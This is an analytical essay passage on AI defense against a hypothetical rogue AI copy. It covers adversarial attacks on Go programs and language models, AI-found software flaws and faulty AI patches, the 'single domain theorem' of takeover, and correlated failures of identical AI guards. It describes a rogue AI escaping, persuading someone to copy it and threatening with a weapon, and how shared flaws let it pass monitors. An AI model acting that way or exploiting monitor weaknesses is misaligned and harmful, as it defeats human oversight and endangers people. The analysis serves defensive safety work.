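The adversary's weakness as a player is the strongest support here for the attacker's case. In Lohn's more hopeful picture of defense, a stronger AI finds everything that a weaker one finds. KataGo had far more training than its novice-level opponent and still missed a method that the opponent found. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

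But self-play trained KataGo's copies to win games against an equal opponent that was learning at the same time, whereas defending copies would search for weaknesses. Self-play never held one copy fixed while the other searched for any way to beat it. When researchers set up that search, it needed no secret information or access to the weights, so KataGo's developers could have run it first and found the passing weakness in about 20 GPU-days.

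A rogue copy of KataGo that only played its best Go would have missed the cyclic attack, just like the other copies. To find it, the rogue would have had to look for weaknesses in the other copies by practicing against them. It could have done this in private by playing against its own weights, which were identical to theirs. The defending copies could have done the same, probably with more computing power.

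The KataGo case supports the claim that defenders could have found the weakness first, but finding it would not have guaranteed a fix. In the nine-round experiment, the defenders repeatedly ran the attacker's search, and a new search still succeeded. They would have needed to find and learn from enough different rings to grasp what the rings had in common. Adding copies of KataGo to play ordinary games would not have achieved this.

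Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully secure if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks. The main obstacle is finding those attacks. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender, so a search that needs less computing power would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which looks for situations where a program plays badly and does so without training an adversary. A rogue could use such a search too, but the defenders have more to gain from it if they need hundreds of examples and the rogue needs only one.

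Defenders might also do better if they kept learning during the contest. In all these experiments, the victim stayed fixed while the adversary practiced, so the adversary could lose any number of games without the victim learning from them. Tseng and colleagues mention defenses that update while an attacker is trying to learn an exploit. These would not stop a rogue from practicing on stolen weights, but an attack developed this way might fail against a version that had since changed.

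A checker can be much weaker than the system it watches and still catch a mistake that every copy of that system makes, provided it judges things differently. For example, an amateur looking at one of KataGo's games could see that the ring was in danger. But it is hard to know when to believe the checker, because when an amateur and KataGo disagree about Go, the amateur is usually wrong.

### When both sides spend more

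Go is one game, and its programs are small next to today's language models. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how attack and defense in language models change with computing power. Most of their tests used models trained to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The attacker added a short string of text to a message the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model then misclassified it. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters.

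Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tested Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on harmful requests, also found no consistent gain from size.

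Running the attacks for longer had a much more predictable effect. The attacks improve their added text step by step, and their success rate rose smoothly as Howe and colleagues allowed more steps, whether or not the model had been specially trained to resist attacks.

That training also worked. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a collection, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary messages. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. More rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of protection, but they used more computing power overall because each example took more computation to process.

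Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker must spend to keep succeeding against 2 percent of messages as the defender spends more on training. Their results follow roughly this pattern:

A = c × Dˢ

Here D is the computing power used for defensive training, A is the computing power the attacker needs, and c and s are numbers fitted to the results for a given model. If s were 1, doubling D would double A. But s was less than 1 for every model size studied. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by only 41 percent, and the defender would have to quadruple D to double A. If both sides doubled their computing power, the attacker would succeed more often.

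Larger models helped the defender because they took more resources to attack when the resources used for defense stayed the same. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. This extrapolates from models that are small by current standards and from one method of defense. Developers of leading models also use other methods, such as separate filters on inputs and outputs.

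An attack that works 2 percent of the time is also enough for a rogue that can try many messages and needs only one to succeed. But the attacker in this study had to run a new search for each message, while the defender's training protected the model on all of them and would protect every copy that used the new weights.

The defense was weakest against forms of attack that were not used in training. Models trained against text added at the end of a message also resisted text chosen by a different, weaker method. When the researchers moved the added text to a point 90 percent of the way through the message, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

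## From finding a weakness to being protected from it

Finding a weakness before a rogue does protects nobody until someone repairs it. In 2026 AI systems found software flaws much faster than people fixed them. Many AI-written fixes were faulty, and an attacker could learn how to use a flaw from its published fix.

### The 2026 backlog

The fullest public record comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) keeps a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the November 2 version, only 15 more than in early September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent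 of the flaws they knew about.

The true share is higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic separately counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That count was 629 of 5,087, or about 12 percent. A message archived by Openwall (2026) gives the same counts for May 22, when maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6 percent. The share with a fix doubled in just over five months, while the number of reported flaws without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

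Most possible flaws were never reported. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the process. An attacker with the same list could skip the review and try each flaw.

Maintainers have trouble keeping up with the reports they do receive. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to about 70. Many reports also turn out to be wrong or unimportant. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, judging 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be of low severity. Since late October, the developers have required low- and medium-severity reports to be filed publicly, so anyone can read about those flaws before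 a fix exists.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reported in May that serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and the average presumably leaves out the other 455.

VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people find the same flaws while reports wait. The rise is weak evidence of that, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's own. If other people were finding the same flaws, a rogue would probably find many of them too.

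The ledger covers only open-source software, where Anthropic can report a flaw but usually has to wait for someone else to fix it. Companies that own their code may do better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Careful checking also seems to help. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller search, verifies each flaw and sends a demonstration with the report. It says 80 percent of its 120 findings now have a fix.

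A backlog of unrepaired flaws is also a list of targets. Anthropic's public ledger shows only a digital fingerprint of each flaw until the disclosure period ends, so outsiders cannot use it to plan an attack. A rogue AI copy that had worked on the search might have the full list. By VulnCheck's count, attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That count is reassuring about today's attackers, but a rogue copy might need only one flaw that suits its plan.

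### Repairs that leave the flaw in place

AI systems can write patches as well as find flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including a Linux flaw called Copy Fail. They chose flaws that required changes in several parts of a program, and some of their instructions to the models were deliberately wrong. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

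| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed what the program does | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

With correct guidance about the flaw, the share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent. With wrong guidance it fell to 15 percent.

Even the successful fixes were often fragile. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows blocked a route to the dangerous part of the program without making that part safe. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, a user's input could reach a component that ran it as code. The models often disabled certain characters in the input, but the proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. An attacker who rewords the input may still get through, much as new versions of the cyclic attack beat repaired versions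 of KataGo.

These percentages are rough, because the two models also graded the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique that draws on the full paper, reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9 percent of the time. For Copy Fail, 248 of 783 patches brought back a known bug, and the graders caught only 24 of them. The graders may have missed the rest because they were told to treat the official fix as correct, and it contained the same bug, which the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. The misses therefore may not reflect a blind spot shared by the patch writers and the graders.

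The study may also make the models look worse than they are. 1Password concedes that its cost limits and other constraints may have held them back, and the study's six flaws were difficult ones, not typical of all flaws. The study did not measure how often human programmers would have succeeded.

Each attempt cost between two and three dollars, so defenders can afford many. If a quarter of attempts succeed and each is independent, ten attempts will include at least one clean fix about 95 percent of the time. In practice, success depended heavily on the flaw, so ten attempts at a hard one might all fail. Defenders also have to identify a good patch among the ten, and a copy of the model that wrote them may choose wrongly if it has the same misunderstanding of the flaw.

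### What a published patch gives away

Once a patch is public, anyone can compare the program before and after it to find the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly AI can turn that information into an attack. They gave 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript to Claude Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them. The first took just under an hour. Mozilla publishes such patches in its source code before it releases the update, so an attacker working at that speed would have had the attack 18 days before users could install the fix.

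The same approach worked on Windows, even though Microsoft keeps its source code secret. Working from 21 patches, Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Defenders who use such ratings to decide what to fix first may therefore leave the wrong flaws open.

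The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine by itself, without the browser's other protections, and a real attacker would still have to reach a target and avoid detection. This is still a large change from 2017, when the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch.

Installing a patch everywhere takes far longer than an hour. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organization's devices. Many organizations are slower. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

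If defending copies find a flaw first, they can help a rogue AI that would never have found it. If people publish the repair, the rogue can learn the flaw from it and attack any machine that hasn't been repaired yet.

Defenders can reduce this danger by installing repairs before they publish them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, patches flaws privately and gives members the repaired programs before disclosure. Members that run networks can also block attacks in other ways in the meantime. But everyone outside the coalition has to wait, and a rogue working inside a member company might see the private patches.

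### Removing a whole class of flaws

Xiao and colleagues consider reducing the supply of flaws a more durable solution than patching faster. One way is to rewrite critical components in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which by default stops programs from reading or writing memory they should not access. Another is to make a type of attack fail even if the bug remains. With a hardware shadow stack, for example, the processor keeps a protected second copy of the addresses a program's functions will return to. If an attacker changes an address in the ordinary copy, the two no longer match and the processor stops the program.

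This kind of repair suits cases where defenders don't know what the rogue has found. They don't have to find individual flaws, so the repair also covers flaws their copies would have missed. Publishing it also doesn't point attackers to a particular flaw.

Memory errors make up about two-thirds of the catalogued flaws that Anthropic's dashboard described in early November. The other third includes some of the most serious. A flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL let an attacker forge security certificates for any website, and another in the messaging program Rocket.Chat let an attacker gain administrator powers without logging in. Both were logic errors, which memory-safe languages do not prevent.

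Removing most of a program's flaws may not be enough to protect it. Suppose a program has 300 flaws, of which 200 are memory errors, and a rogue has a 1 percent chance of finding each flaw. If defenders remove all 200 memory errors, the chance that the rogue finds at least one flaw falls only from 95 to 63 percent. To get it below 5 percent, they could leave no more than five flaws.

Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input, might achieve that for small, critical components. Lohn suggests that if AI helps defenders prove more systems secure, even a superhuman attacker will have fewer ways in. But a proof does not cover requirements missing from the specification, and if copies of one model write the specification, they may all overlook the same requirement. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors in their AI-written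 missile-defense programs to weaknesses in the specification.

Cost is another limit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that some well-equipped companies will benefit from formal verification, while most depend on old software and have too few security staff. Rewriting that software can also introduce new flaws.

### Retraining a deployed model

A flaw in the defending copies themselves is harder to repair than a flaw in ordinary software. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines and change only those. In a model, the flaw may be spread across billions of weights, so the developer has to train the model on examples of better behavior and then test whether the flaw is gone. The repair works only as far as the model generalizes from those examples, and the training may change behavior that was fine before. KataGo, for example, became more resistant to attack but weaker at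 ordinary Go.

Distributing the repair is easier. A developer that runs every copy on its own servers can replace them all at once, so there is no long period when only some are repaired. An attacker also can't read what changed from the new weights, though one with access to both versions could compare their answers. A rogue AI that escaped with the old weights would still have the flaw.

But all the copies receive the same training, so if it introduces a new flaw, they all have it. A cautious developer could keep some copies on the old version for a while and compare the two versions. Until a repair is ready, the developer can filter the copies' inputs or move the copies to work where the flaw does not matter.

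### Whether one open weakness is enough

If finding and repair both fail, the rogue has a weakness it can use. The 2025 *single domain theorem* implies that this could be decisive. It holds that a rogue that can win in one domain sufficient for takeover, such as hacking or persuasion, defeats the whole defense, however strong the defenders are elsewhere.

The theorem is true almost by definition, since a domain "suffices" only if winning there is enough, but it does not show that any such domain exists. One hypothetical example is an AI that escapes its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again. But the AI has to succeed at hacking, persuasion and operating a weapon, and defenders could stop it at any of those steps.

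Exploiting one weakness is also far from winning a whole domain, because an intruder usually has to get past several defenses. Lohn adds that defenders can make each one slower to pass. They can lock an account after too many wrong passwords, or hold a large file transfer until a person approves it. Many stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, so a rogue that completes most of them in seconds still has to wait for the slowest, which gives defenders time to notice.

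Failed attempts can expose the rogue's methods and the computers it works from. An attacker that wants to stay inside a network may also have to succeed many times, because defenders can expel it whenever they find it.

Defenders can also limit the damage from a successful attack. Lohn's examples include secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots. A rogue that erases a company's files gains much less if the company can restore them the same day.

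AI may weaken some of these protections. Lohn notes that an attacker who only wants to cause havoc could attack a police station, a dam and the electric grid at the same time, and needs only one attack to work. Defenders may have to wait for approval before they erase a compromised device, and companies have little legal freedom to attack the attacker's computers in return. The protections also come from computer networks and may not apply in other domains. For example, a contagious pathogen can keep spreading after release without further action by the attacker.

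### Five barriers with one flaw in common

Suppose an attack has to pass five barriers and has a 50 percent chance of passing each. If the barriers are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If all five are copies of a model with the same flaw, and the attack has a 50 percent chance of exploiting that flaw, its chance of passing all five is 50 percent, the same as if there were only one barrier.

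Real barriers probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of attacks that all five barriers treat alike, either stopping them all together or letting them all through. If the barriers are independent for the remaining attacks, then

chance of passing all five = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 0.5⁵

| Share of attacks that all five barriers treat alike | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
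| 10% | 8% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 50% |

Adding more barriers of the same kind soon stops helping. At a share of 10 percent, even a thousand barriers would let through 5 percent of attacks. Adding one barrier that also let through 50 percent of attacks, but failed independently of the others, would halve the figure in every row.

The table's figures apply to a rogue that does not know which attacks the barriers treat alike. A rogue that does know can limit itself to those attacks, and its chance is then 50 percent in every row except the first.

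The rogue may also try again. With five independent barriers, 22 independent attempts would give it about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Exposure changes this. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gives defenders a chance q of stopping the rogue for good, then its chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose q is 20 percent. The rogue would eventually get past five independent barriers about 14 percent of the time. If the barriers shared one flaw, and each attempt had a fresh 50 percent chance of exploiting it, the rogue would eventually succeed 83 percent of the time.

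### Defenders of a different lineage

The obvious remedy is to use different models as barriers. Software engineers developed a similar idea in the 1970s called N-version programming. Separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the computer takes a majority vote on each answer. This method depends on the programs making different mistakes.

The classic test of that assumption, which Ron and colleagues repeated with AI, dates from 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program then ran on a million random tests. Six never failed, and the others each failed on less than 1 percent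 of the tests.

But the programs often failed together. At least two were wrong on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had misunderstood the same geometry. One way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to see whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first identified all appeared at both universities.

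In the AI version of the experiment, using different programming languages did little to keep programs from failing on the same tests. Ron and colleagues counted 429 tests on which at least two programs failed. Shape of Code counted such tests separately for each language and found 426 in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust. If both counts are right, two or more programs in each language failed on at least 416 of the same 429 tests.

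Diversity still helped Ron and colleagues, whose majority votes cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per trio. Knight and Leveson concluded only that diversity might give less protection than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Diversity among AI guards from different companies probably also helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. Their errors are strongly correlated, though their searches for flaws only partly overlap.

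Shape of Code points out that N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, and that AI has made them much cheaper. Running five different models as guards need not cost more than running five copies of one. But a company has to test and maintain each model, and some may be weaker than the company's own model.

Diversity can also give an attacker more ways in. Suppose any one of five guards can open a door, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of fooling each guard. If the guards are identical, the attacker gets in 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, at least one opens the door 41 percent of the time. If all five have to agree to open it, identical guards still let the attacker in 10 percent of the time, but independent guards do so only 0.001 percent of the time. Defenders therefore benefit from different guards only if the attacker has to fool all or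 most of them.

A cheaper option is to vary what one model produces. Lohn suggests asking AI systems not to repeat their designs and decisions exactly. That could stop one attack from working on everything that copies of the model build, but it would do less about a flaw in the weights those copies share.

Knight and Leveson advise against relying on chance to produce useful differences. Hardware engineers study how several parts could fail from the same cause and change the design to prevent it. Defenders could do the same by looking for attacks that fool every copy of an AI system and adding a barrier that those attacks cannot affect. For example, a simple limit on how much data can leave a network applies regardless of what any message says.

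### Human checks

People differ more than another AI model does from the copies of a rogue AI that defend against it. They share no weights with the rogue. People are often the weak link in security, but Lohn notes that hackers cannot control them directly. If a person independently caught half of the attacks that got past all five identical barriers, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 50 to 25 percent.

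This works only if the person looks at the evidence itself. Someone who reads only a copy's summary will probably miss whatever the copy missed. People are also slow and scarce, as the backlog at Project Glasswing shows, so they can check only a small share of what AI systems do. Their time is probably best spent deciding whether to approve rare and drastic actions, such as deleting a company's backups. Lohn warns that as organizations hand more work to AI, their staff may lose the skill to take over when the AI fails.

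A system can act on a disagreement between checkers without establishing which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red when their results differed. A company could similarly pause an AI system's action whenever two dissimilar guards disagreed about it, and let a person decide. But if the guards disagreed about 1 percent of a million harmless actions a day, people would have to review 10,000 pauses a day. The method also misses any mistake that both guards make.
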